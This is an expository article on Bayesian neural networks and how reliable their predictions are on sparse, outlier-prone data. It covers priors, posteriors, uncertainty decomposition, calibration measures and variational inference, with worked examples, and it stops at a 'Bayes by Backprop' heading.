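# Bayesian neural networks and the reliability of their predictions on sparse, outlier-prone data

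## Point-estimate training, outliers and what reliable prediction means

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. Ordinary training finds a single value for each weight. Bayesian training keeps every setting of the weights that is still plausible given the data, and the network's prediction is an average over those settings. This may improve accuracy, but Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) say in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* that the main aim is a better idea of how uncertain a prediction is.

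A network with one fixed setting of its weights returns an answer to any input. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that still returns an answer for a photograph of a pizza. Miani accepts that larger models and datasets reduce this overconfidence but argues that they do not eliminate it. Someone with forty training examples, a few of them wrong, cannot count on even that reduction.

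### From a loss to a probability

In its simplest form, a neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function: $l_i = s_i(W_i l_{i-1} + b_i)$. If $w$ is the list of all the matrices and vectors, the network is a function $f(x; w)$ from an input $x$ to an output. Training searches for a $w$ that makes the loss small, where the loss is a number that grows with the mismatch between outputs and targets.

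The usual losses are negative log-likelihoods, so each one carries an assumption about noise. Suppose that a numerical target $y$ equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$-\log p(y \mid x, w) = \frac{(y - f(x;w))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

For independent examples, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. If $\sigma$ is fixed, only the squared term depends on the weights, so minimising squared error maximises the probability of the observed targets. In classification, the network outputs a probability for each class, and the negative log-likelihood of the observed class $c$ is $-\log p_c$, the cross-entropy loss. A probability of 0.8 on the right class gives a loss of 0.22, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

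A network can also output a noise variance for each input. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the loss for training such a network as $\log \sigma^2(x) + (y-\mu(x))^2/\sigma^2(x)$, where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted mean and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the predicted variance. The network can then express aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the targets. It still has only one value per weight, so it cannot express epistemic uncertainty, the doubt about which weights are right.

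The weights that minimise the summed negative log-likelihood are the maximum-likelihood estimate. To get from there to the MAP estimate (maximum a posteriori), add a prior, a distribution over the weights that represents what was plausible before the data. Bayes' rule makes the posterior density proportional to likelihood times prior, and the MAP estimate is the highest point of that product. With a Gaussian prior of mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ on each weight, taking negative logarithms gives

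$$\hat{w}_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(y_i - f(x_i;w))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

The last term is the L2 penalty on large weights. Jospin and colleagues derive the same correspondence for priors in general, and note that no theoretical argument favors a Gaussian prior over any other. Practitioners prefer it because it is mathematically convenient.

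The penalty stays the same size while the sum over examples grows with $n$, so the prior matters most when there are few examples. In a model with one weight that predicts the same number for every input, and with $\sigma = \tau = 1$, two readings that average 3 give a maximum-likelihood estimate of 3 and a MAP estimate of 2. A hundred readings with the same average give a MAP estimate of 2.97. The full Bayesian prediction from the two readings also centres on 2 and differs from the MAP prediction only in being wider.

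This is why MAP is the fair baseline. A Bayesian network uses a prior, so if it is compared with an unpenalised maximum-likelihood network, any gain mixes the benefit of the prior with the benefit of averaging over weights. Valdenegro-Toro's experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has a similar problem. It compares a plain network with one that uses Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off units at random during both training and prediction and averages many passes. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is around 40% smaller with Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout during training is itself a form of regularisation, so the comparison cannot show how much of the reduction comes from the averaging. A network with dropout only in training would have been a better control.

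### Few examples, and three things that go by the name of outlier

Sparse data here means few training examples for the function that the network has to learn. It is different from sparse weights, which means that most of a network's weights are zero, however much data the network has to learn from. Data can be sparse for some inputs even when the training set is a reasonable size, because sparsity depends on how many examples lie near the input in question. Valdenegro-Toro gives the hypothetical example of a training set with one cat and 100 dogs. A network trained on it does tolerably with dogs but fails on many cats.

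"Outlier" is an even looser term, and a hypothetical example shows three of its uses. A network forecasts tomorrow's water level at a town bridge from today's rainfall reading at an upstream gauge. The gauge and the bridge's level sensor both fail occasionally, and the training data covers 200 days.

On one of those days the bridge sensor logs 24 metres when the true level was 2.4. The rainfall is ordinary and only the target is corrupt. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, call this a vertical outlier. They show the same decimal-point error in a set of five length measurements, where recording 6.31 as 63.1 raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65. The mean is the maximum-likelihood estimate under Gaussian noise. In classification, the counterpart of a vertical outlier is a mislabelled example.

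On another day the rainfall figure is extreme. If a cloudburst caused it and the river rose accordingly, the day is what Rousseeuw and Hubert call a good leverage point, and it improves the fit. If the gauge jammed and reported 300 millimetres on a dry day, the river did not rise, and the day is a bad leverage point. *Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* (2018) explains that instrument error adds variation to an input that nothing in the target matches, which flattens the slope of an ordinary least-squares fit. A bad leverage point can also be a correct measurement from a different population. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's data on a cluster of 47 stars, four correctly measured giant stars pull the least-squares line of brightness against temperature so far that it slopes the wrong way.

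These definitions come from linear regression, where one can fit a line to most of the data and check whether a remote point lies near it. A flexible network has no such line to extend, and its fitted curve can often bend to pass through an isolated point. Without neighbouring points for comparison, it may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether the cloudburst was real.

The remaining sense of "outlier" concerns inputs that arrive after training. The gauge might develop a new fault and transmit −999, a value absent from the record, or a thaw might bring a kind of flood that the 200 days never included. Either would be an out-of-distribution input. It cannot have distorted the weights, because it was not in the training data. The danger is only that the network will make a confident forecast for a situation it has learned nothing about. The same 300-millimetre misreading can be a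 training outlier in one year and an unfamiliar input in another, so showing that a method copes with training outliers does not show that it copes with unfamiliar inputs, or vice versa.

### Measuring reliability

The first measure of prediction quality is error, usually the root mean squared error for regression or the share of wrong classes for classification. Neither accounts for the model's confidence. In a two-class problem, a classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.51 has the same accuracy as one that gives it 0.99.

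Most measures that take confidence into account are scoring rules, which calculate a score from the predicted distribution and the observed outcome. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) define a rule as strictly proper if reporting the true distribution, and no other, gives a forecaster the best expected score. Three such rules appear repeatedly in work on Bayesian neural networks.

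The log predictive density is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the predictive distribution assigns to the observed target. Higher values are better. The log score is the negative of this quantity. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the log score on the training data, and evaluation computes it on test data. The Brier score is the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. When there are several classes, Valdenegro-Toro averages the squared differences over the classes. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, whereas the log score has no upper limit.

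For numerical targets there is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the predicted probability of a value no greater than $z$. Lower is better. It needs no density, as *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) notes, so one can compute it from a handful of sampled predictions. For a forecast of one exact number it reduces to the absolute error, which allows a direct comparison with a network that states no uncertainty.

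The choice between these rules matters when the data contain outliers. If the prediction is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the target lies 10 units from its centre, the log score is about 50.9 and the CRPS about 9.4. A few bad readings in the test set can therefore dominate the average log score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores may rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so a method can do better on one score and worse on the other without any error in the experiment. The choice of target also matters, because a forecast that allows for sensor faults scores well against the recorded water levels and less well against the true ones.

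Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are correct. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of those (60%) are correct. The classifier is overconfident by 0.1 in the first bin and has no gap in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

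A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidences don't show which predictions to trust. The classifier in the example is right 72 times in 100, and a rival that made the same predictions with a confidence of 0.72 every time would have an ECE of zero. Valdenegro-Toro lists this as a degenerate case. The Brier score, for which lower is better, does distinguish the two. With each confidence treated as a forecast of whether the prediction is right, the original classifier scores 0.198 and the uninformative rival 0.202. ECE is also hard to estimate on small test sets, because the measured accuracy of a bin of ten predictions with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. For regression, calibration can be checked by testing whether 90% intervals contain the target about 90% of the time.

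Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a ranking task in which the network's uncertainty serves as the score. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network assigned very low uncertainty to some of the clothing. Clothing is also easy to distinguish from digits, and an AUROC always depends on which unfamiliar data the experimenter chose.

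Users of a classifier often need to decide when to hand a case to a person. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted predictions (the risk) against the fraction accepted (the coverage), with the most confident predictions accepted first. The classifier above has a risk of 20% at 60% coverage and 28% at full coverage. Its uninformative alternative has an expected risk of 28% at every level of coverage. Any increasing rescaling of the confidences leaves the curve unchanged but can change the ECE substantially, so a classifier can be well calibrated without ordering its predictions usefully, and vice versa.

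### The argument for averaging over weights

The case for expecting a Bayesian network to do well on these measures, when data are few and some are bad, has four premises.

1. With few data, many settings of the weights fit about equally well.
2. Averaging over those settings widens the predictions wherever the settings disagree.
3. The approximation that the practitioner fits, in place of the exact posterior, preserves that disagreement.
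4. The prior and the noise model describe the data adequately, outliers included.

Jospin and colleagues conclude, with little qualification, that Bayesian networks are better calibrated than classical ones, learn from small datasets without overfitting, and show high epistemic uncertainty away from the training data. But each of these claims can fail while the others hold.

Many weight settings may fit the data and still compute the same function. Jospin and colleagues describe how swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same. Such duplicates add nothing to a prediction. Different settings are useful only if they fit the same 200 days and give different outputs elsewhere.

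Averaging reduces overconfidence when plausible networks make different predictions. If three networks predict flood probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.25, their average is 0.60, which removes the false certainty of the first. But plausible networks can also make the same wrong prediction. If the architecture and the prior lead all of them to extend the rainfall curve in the same way, the average is as confident as any one of them, however far the input is from the data.

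The approximation can lose disagreement that the exact posterior contains. Miani warns that overly simple distributions over weights bring little or no advantage over a single setting. Valdenegro-Toro found a similar problem on a noisy sine curve, where the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout should have shrunk as the training set grew but stayed about the same.

Misspecification undermines the last premise. A model is misspecified when no setting of its weights makes it match the process behind the data. A distribution over the weights of one fixed model covers only what that model can represent, so it doesn't capture this problem, although Valdenegro-Toro counts misspecification as a source of epistemic uncertainty, which it is in a broad sense. If the noise model is Gaussian with a small variance, for example, the model can't represent the 24-metre reading as a sensor fault, whatever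 its weights. More data do not help, because the posterior narrows as examples accumulate whether or not the noise model is right. After another thousand days of readings from the same faulty sensor, the network's forecast would still be distorted, but its estimated uncertainty would be smaller.

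## Treating weights as unknown quantities with a prior

A Bayesian neural network needs a noise model and a prior, as MAP training does, but it uses them to compute the whole posterior distribution over the weights instead of only its highest point. David MacKay published a practical version in 1992, and Radford Neal's 1995 doctoral thesis extended it to very large networks. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, list both among the notable early works.

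### The posterior and the predictive distribution

Let $D$ be the training data, consisting of $n$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and a target $y_i$. Bayes' rule for the weights $w$ is

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(w)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)}{\int p(w')\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w')\,dw'}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior density, and $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$ is the probability of the $i$-th target under the noise model with weights $w$. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the examples are independent given the weights. The left-hand side is the posterior density. The denominator, called the evidence, is the integral of the numerator over all possible weights $w'$, which makes the posterior integrate to one.

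MAP training does not require computing the evidence, because dividing by a constant does not move the posterior's peak. Calculating the full posterior does require the evidence, which nobody can compute directly for a real network. A grid with only ten values for each of 1,000 weights would have $10^{1000}$ points, so practitioners approximate the posterior instead.

For a new input $x^*$ with unknown target $y^*$, the predictive distribution is

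$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Each setting of the weights gives its own distribution for $y^*$, and the integral averages these distributions in proportion to the posterior probability of each setting. In practice, as Jospin and colleagues describe, one draws several settings from the posterior, runs the network once with each, and averages the results. Prediction from a point estimate is the special case in which the posterior has all its mass on one setting. If the posterior is very narrow, or if the outputs hardly change across it, averaging gives almost the same prediction as a point estimate.

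The weights in this model are latent variables, meaning unobserved quantities that help explain the observed data. The record at the town bridge contains rainfall and water levels but no weights, so we have to infer them. Their distribution describes what we know about them, and using it does not require believing that they were generated at random.

Some latent variables belong to a single example, such as the true water level on a day when the sensor failed, but the weights are shared by all examples, which makes learning possible. If the weights were known, yesterday's water level would add nothing to a forecast from today's rainfall, but because they are unknown, every observation changes the forecast for every other input.

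Wilson and Izmailov point out that Bayesian model averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and that the data have not yet identified it. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows towards a single setting. If the truth is a combination of several settings, the average may appear to get worse with more data.

### A model with one weight

With a single weight and Gaussian distributions, every quantity has an exact formula. Suppose that $y = wx + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ and the prior on $w$ are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The two observations are $y = 1.2$ at $x = 1$ and $y = 1.9$ at $x = 2$.

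The maximum-likelihood estimate minimises $(1.2 - w)^2 + (1.9 - 2w)^2$. It equals $\sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2 = (1.2 + 3.8)/(1 + 4) = 1.0$.

To find the posterior, multiply the prior by the likelihood and take the logarithm:

$$\log p(w \mid D) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[w^2 + (1.2-w)^2 + (1.9-2w)^2\right] + \text{const} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6\left(w - \tfrac{5}{6}\right)^2 + \text{const}.$$

This is the logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean $5/6 \approx 0.83$ and variance $1/6$. The prior has pulled the estimate from 1.0 towards zero. The precision, which is the reciprocal of the variance, is 6. The prior contributes 1 to it, the observation at $x = 1$ contributes $1^2 = 1$, and the observation at $x = 2$ contributes $2^2 = 4$, so an observation whose input is further from zero reduces the uncertainty in the slope more.

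For a new input $x^*$, the prediction is $wx^* + \varepsilon$. Its mean is $0.83x^*$, and its variance is the sum of two independent parts:

$$\text{Var}(y^* \mid x^*, D) = 1 + \frac{(x^*)^2}{6}.$$

The Bayesian predictive variance is 1.17 at $x^* = 1$ and 17.7 at $x^* = 10$. The MAP prediction has the same mean as the Bayesian prediction at each point, but its variance is 1 everywhere. At $x^* = 10$, the MAP 95% interval runs from about 6.4 to 10.3, while the Bayesian interval runs from about 0.1 to 16.6.

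The variance grows because the input multiplies any error in the slope. Slopes of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3 are all plausible under the posterior. They give predictions of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3 at $x^* = 1$, and 4, 8 and 13 at $x^* = 10$.

Uncertainty does not always rise with distance from the data, even in this example. At $x^* = 0$ there are no observations, yet the slope contributes no variance because the model assumes that the line passes through the origin. The variance grows with distance from zero, which happens to increase along with distance from the data on the right-hand side.

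The posterior variance also does not depend on the targets, only on the inputs, the prior and the assumed noise. A badly wrong target would therefore shift the posterior mean but leave the uncertainty unchanged.

In a nonlinear network, predictions can instead agree more closely far from the data. Suppose for comparison that $\tanh(wx)$, a curve that flattens out at 1, replaces the line and the posterior on $w$ is unchanged. Weights one standard deviation either side of the mean, 0.43 and 1.24, give outputs of 0.40 and 0.85 at $x = 1$, but 0.9996 and 1.0000 at $x = 10$, which is much further from the data.

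Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, produce straight lines far out in any direction. They behave more like the original example in those regions, but between groups of data points their uncertainty depends on where the bends can fall. Wilson and Izmailov write that uncertainty increases away from the data because a greater variety of solutions fits the data there. This is reasonable to expect of a flexible network, but whether it happens depends on the choice of function.

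### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The variance of 17.7 at $x^* = 10$ has an aleatoric part of 1, from the noise, and an epistemic part of 16.7, from the unknown slope. With fifty observations at each of the two inputs, the slope's posterior variance would fall to 1/251 and the epistemic part to 0.4, while the aleatoric part would still be 1.

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, gives the general form of this split for regression. If $f(x;w)$ is the mean prediction,

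$$\text{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\text{Var}(y \mid x, w)\right] + \text{Var}_{w}\left(f(x;w)\right),$$

where both outer operations run over the posterior. The epistemic term is the variance of the network's output, and the spread of the weights matters only through it.

Noise that is aleatoric in one model may be predictable in another. If the river forecast also used soil moisture, it would explain some of the scatter around the rainfall curve. The noise variance may be unknown too, as it surely would be after two observations. *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks* (Monemi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance its own posterior alongside the weights. It reports better predictions than with a fixed variance on a simulated function and a genetic dataset. Both versions treat the weights as uncertain, so weight uncertainty alone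 cannot explain the gain.

For classification, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. It is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. The entropy of the predictive distribution splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{H\left[p(y \mid x, D)\right]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H\left[p(y \mid x, w)\right]\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

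The expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The remainder is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much learning the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising the split in 2018 and describes it as standard in several applications, including choosing which examples to label next.

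Suppose that the posterior consists of two equally plausible networks, A and B, each of which predicts the probability of a flood.

| Network A | Network B | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

When the networks disagree confidently, the average is 0.50 and nearly all of the uncertainty is epistemic. More observations of similar days would show which network is right. When both networks give 0.50, the average is the same but none of the uncertainty is epistemic, so more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Someone who sees only the average cannot distinguish these cases. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the mixed case in the last row, where the doubt is about how noisy the outcome is.

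*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reviews work showing that mutual information lacks several properties one might want in a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For example, it is not highest under complete ignorance. If every flood probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, compared with the 0.92 bits for two confident networks that disagree.

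The same paper instead splits the variance of each class label, with $\text{Var}_w[p(y_c \mid x, w)]$ as the epistemic part, and reports that this avoids the violations. On this example, the variance still ranks the cases in the same order, with 0.08 for the even spread and 0.24 for the conflict. This order is a fault if the measure should track ignorance rather than disagreement.

Variance can also miss disagreement between networks. Suppose one network forecasts a water level close to 3 metres, while another forecasts either 2 or 4 metres, depending on whether a sluice gate opens. Both forecasts have a mean of 3, so the epistemic part of the variance is zero. Mutual information detects the difference because it compares the full distributions, and *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) argues for it on this basis.

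A more practical problem is that users compute the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from a handful of networks. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes some combinations of the two impossible. If two networks give a flood an average probability of 0.95, their predictions can be no further apart than 1.0 and 0.9. The total entropy is 0.29 bits, and at least 0.23 of that has to count as aleatoric. With twenty networks, nineteen could give the flood a probability of 1 and one could give it 0. The average would still be 0.95, but all 0.29 bits would be epistemic.

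This affects confident predictions most. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Christensen and colleagues found that the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for their largest networks. Part of that fall may come from the arithmetic of small samples, although they do not think it is the only cause. The aleatoric measure was also often better than the epistemic one for recognising images from classes left out of training, which is the opposite of what one would expect from their names.

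### What a prior over weights implies about functions

A prior can make a model's predictions more confident as well as less. If the one-weight model had a prior variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the same two observations would give a posterior mean of 0.05 and a predictive variance at $x^* = 10$ of only 1.95. The forecast would be narrow and close to zero because the prior puts most of its probability on slopes near zero. This is easy to see with one weight because the prior is a distribution over slopes, and anyone who knows the problem can judge whether a slope of 1 is plausible.

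People have opinions about the function a network should represent, such as whether the water level should rise smoothly with rainfall, but not about the value of any particular weight among thousands. The architecture and the prior over weights together determine a prior over functions, and Wilson and Izmailov say the weight prior has no meaning in isolation.

The default prior is an independent Gaussian with mean zero on each weight. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, objects that practitioners often treat this prior as uninformative when it is not. In high dimensions, nearly all its mass lies in a thin shell around the origin. If a network has 10,000 weights, each with a standard Gaussian prior, the length of the weight vector is almost always between 98 and 102. The prior density is highest where every weight is zero, but draws from the prior are almost never near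 that point.

A standard Gaussian prior on the weights can strongly favor extreme predictions. A two-class classifier with no hidden layer, for example, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function. If it has 100 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, the sum has a standard deviation of 10 under this prior. Before training, about 65% of classifiers drawn from the prior therefore give one of the classes a probability above 0.99. The average probability over all draws is exactly 0.5, so it does not reveal these extreme predictions. Reducing the prior variance of each weight to 1/100 makes them rarer than one in 100,000.

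Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found a similar pattern in a realistic network. They drew weights from a standard Gaussian for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and applied the networks to the CIFAR-10 training images. Any one network gave most of its probability to the same few classes for every image. Averaged over 100 draws, the predictions were close to uniform. They concluded that this prior is poor. A common rule for scaling the weights to the size of each layer gave similar results.

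Wilson and Izmailov defend broad Gaussian priors with evidence from untrained networks. They drew random weights for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, and found that its outputs for two MNIST images were more strongly correlated when the images showed the same digit. They also cite an experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 54% to 71%.

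These findings are compatible. A prior can contain sensible assumptions about which images are alike and poor ones about how often each class occurs. A large dataset would correct the poor assumptions, but forty examples may not. The defence also relies on convolutional architectures, which suit images, so it is weaker for an ordinary fully connected network trained on a small table of measurements.

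### Wide networks and Gaussian processes

For very wide networks, the prior over functions can be described exactly as a Gaussian process, which *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) defines as a distribution over functions whose outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean function and kernel specify it completely, where the kernel gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs.

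Consider a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units, $f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, \varphi(u_j^\top x + b_j)$, where $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function, $u_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of unit $j$, and $v_j$ is its outgoing weight. Give the outgoing weights independent priors with mean zero and variance $\sigma_v^2 / H$. The output is then a sum of many small, independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, it becomes Gaussian as $H$ grows, and the same holds jointly for several inputs. The kernel in the limit is

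$$k(x, x') = \sigma_v^2\, \mathbb{E}_{u,b}\left[\varphi(u^\top x + b)\,\varphi(u^\top x' + b)\right].$$

Neal showed that, under a suitably scaled prior on the weights, a network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as the layer widens. Others later extended this result to deep and convolutional networks. In this limit, if the noise is Gaussian, the posterior has a closed form, so we don't need to approximate an integral over weights. Its variance does not depend on the observed targets, just as in the one-weight model.

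In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is fixed before training, so the hidden units cannot adapt to the data. Fortuin recalls MacKay's question of whether researchers had discarded something valuable, since people choose neural networks for their greater flexibility. The central limit theorem requires priors with finite variance. With infinite-variance priors, the limit is a stable process, where a few units can have large effects however wide the layer is.

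### Alternatives to the Gaussian

A simple way to loosen the Gaussian prior is to give its variance a prior as well. The result is a scale mixture, an average of Gaussians of different widths. With a suitable prior on the variance, this mixture is a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. A standard Gaussian puts a weight beyond ±5 about once in 1.7 million draws, while a Student-t with three degrees of freedom does so about once in 65. The Laplace distribution has tails between these two. Heavy tails on the weights allow a few strong connections, whereas heavy tails in the noise model allow a few bad targets.

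In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) examined the weights of ordinarily trained networks for evidence of which prior shape is realistic. The weights were heavy-tailed in fully connected networks, and neighbouring weights were correlated in convolutional networks. Priors with these features improved performance on several image classification datasets. The evidence is indirect, because the distribution of trained weights also reflects the training algorithm and the data, but it suggests that no one prior suits every architecture.

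Shrinkage priors pull most weights close to zero while leaving some large. In the horseshoe prior, each weight follows $w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 \sigma_i^2)$. The shared scale $\tau$ pulls all the weights towards zero, while the individual scale $\sigma_i$ lets a particular weight stay large. Both scales have half-Cauchy priors, which put a lot of mass near zero and have very heavy tails. The resulting sparsity can help when only a few of many inputs matter.

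In *Variational sparse Bayesian neural networks with regularized horseshoe priors and scale mixture priors*, Chen, Sima and colleagues (2025) say that Gaussian priors can overstate predictive uncertainty, whereas the horseshoe prior understates it, especially where there are no data. They combine a horseshoe with a scale mixture to get an intermediate level of uncertainty. However, their network uses an approximate posterior, so its behaviour reflects the approximation as well as the prior.

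Another approach is to specify the prior in terms of functions, for example by choosing a prior on the weights so that the network's functions resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. This fits the way people think about a problem, but *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) notes that these methods need a set of inputs on which to enforce the desired properties, and the user has to decide in advance how far that set extends.

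### Many weight settings, one function

Reordering the units in a hidden layer does not change a network's output, so a network with a hidden layer of ten distinct units has at least $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ weight settings that compute the same function. If every weight has an independent Gaussian prior with the same variance, these reordered settings all have the same posterior density, so the posterior has a separate copy of each peak for every ordering.

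ReLU networks have a further redundancy, since doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights does not change the output. Jospin and colleagues note that a Gaussian prior removes most of this freedom because it favours weights of similar size in each layer.

A Gaussian prior does not remove the redundancy that Rügamer studied, in which several units together compute what one unit could. For example, a ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes $6x$ for a positive input $x$. If two units replace it, with both weights multiplied by $\sqrt{0.5}$ to give about 1.41 and 2.12, each contributes $3x$ and the total is unchanged. The sum of the squared weights also stays at 13, so the prior gives both versions the same density. The unit can also be divided unevenly, so a network with spare units has a continuous range of equivalent weight settings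 as well as separate copies.

Rügamer tested the consequences on simulated data from a network with five hidden units, using training sets of 64 to 16,384 examples. When the fitted network also had five units, its predictions converged on the true function as the data increased, but the variance of the weights across the whole posterior stayed constant. Within one ordering of the units, that variance disappeared. Rügamer counts the remaining variance as epistemic uncertainty that data cannot reduce. It is irrelevant to someone who needs a forecast, because all of those weight settings give the same forecast.

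The spread of the weights is therefore a poor measure of a prediction's uncertainty, and an approximation can cover only one ordering of the units without losing anything.

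## Fitting an approximate posterior by variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior, which is intractable for real networks, with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. This family is usually the mean-field Gaussian, in which each weight has its own mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ and is independent of the others. Gradient descent can find good values of $m$ and $s$, but the independence assumption causes errors even when it does.

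### The evidence lower bound

"Closest" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence of a distribution $q$ from a distribution $p$ is

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\log q(w) - \log p(w)\right].$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The aim is to minimise the divergence of $q$ from the posterior, but the posterior's formula contains the intractable evidence $p(D)$. Substituting Bayes' rule isolates it:

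$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(D \mid w)\right] + \log p(D).$$

Rearranging gives

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w))}_{\text{ELBO}} + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)).$$

The log evidence on the left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Because this divergence is never negative, the ELBO can never exceed the log evidence. The ELBO involves only the prior, the likelihood and $q$, all of which are available.

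The expected log-likelihood measures how well networks drawn from $q$ fit the data. Maximising it alone would shrink every $s$ towards zero and return a maximum-likelihood estimate. The KL term penalises departures from the prior, and it grows when a weight's distribution moves away from the prior's centre or becomes much narrower than the prior.

The one-weight model with two observations shows the trade-off. Its exact posterior is Gaussian, so the family contains it.

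| Approximation $q$ | Expected log-likelihood | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, mean 0 and variance 1 | −6.86 | 0 | −6.86 |
| Mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1 | −1.89 | 2.31 | −4.20 |
| The posterior, mean 5/6 and variance 1/6 | −2.35 | 0.83 | −3.18 |

The narrow distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate fits the data best, but its larger KL term lowers the ELBO by more than the better fit raises it. For the exact posterior, the ELBO equals the log evidence, −3.18.

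The same objective first appeared as a data compression problem, which Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed for neural networks in 1993 and Alex Graves developed in 2011. Suppose a sender and a receiver both know the inputs and the prior, and the sender has to transmit the targets. The sender can transmit a network and then the corrections to its predictions. The KL term is the length of the description of the weights, and the negative expected log-likelihood is the length of the corrections. Describing a weight more precisely takes a longer description, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the corrections by more than the added length. With forty examples there are few corrections to shorten, so few weights are worth describing precisely.

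### Bayes by Backprop

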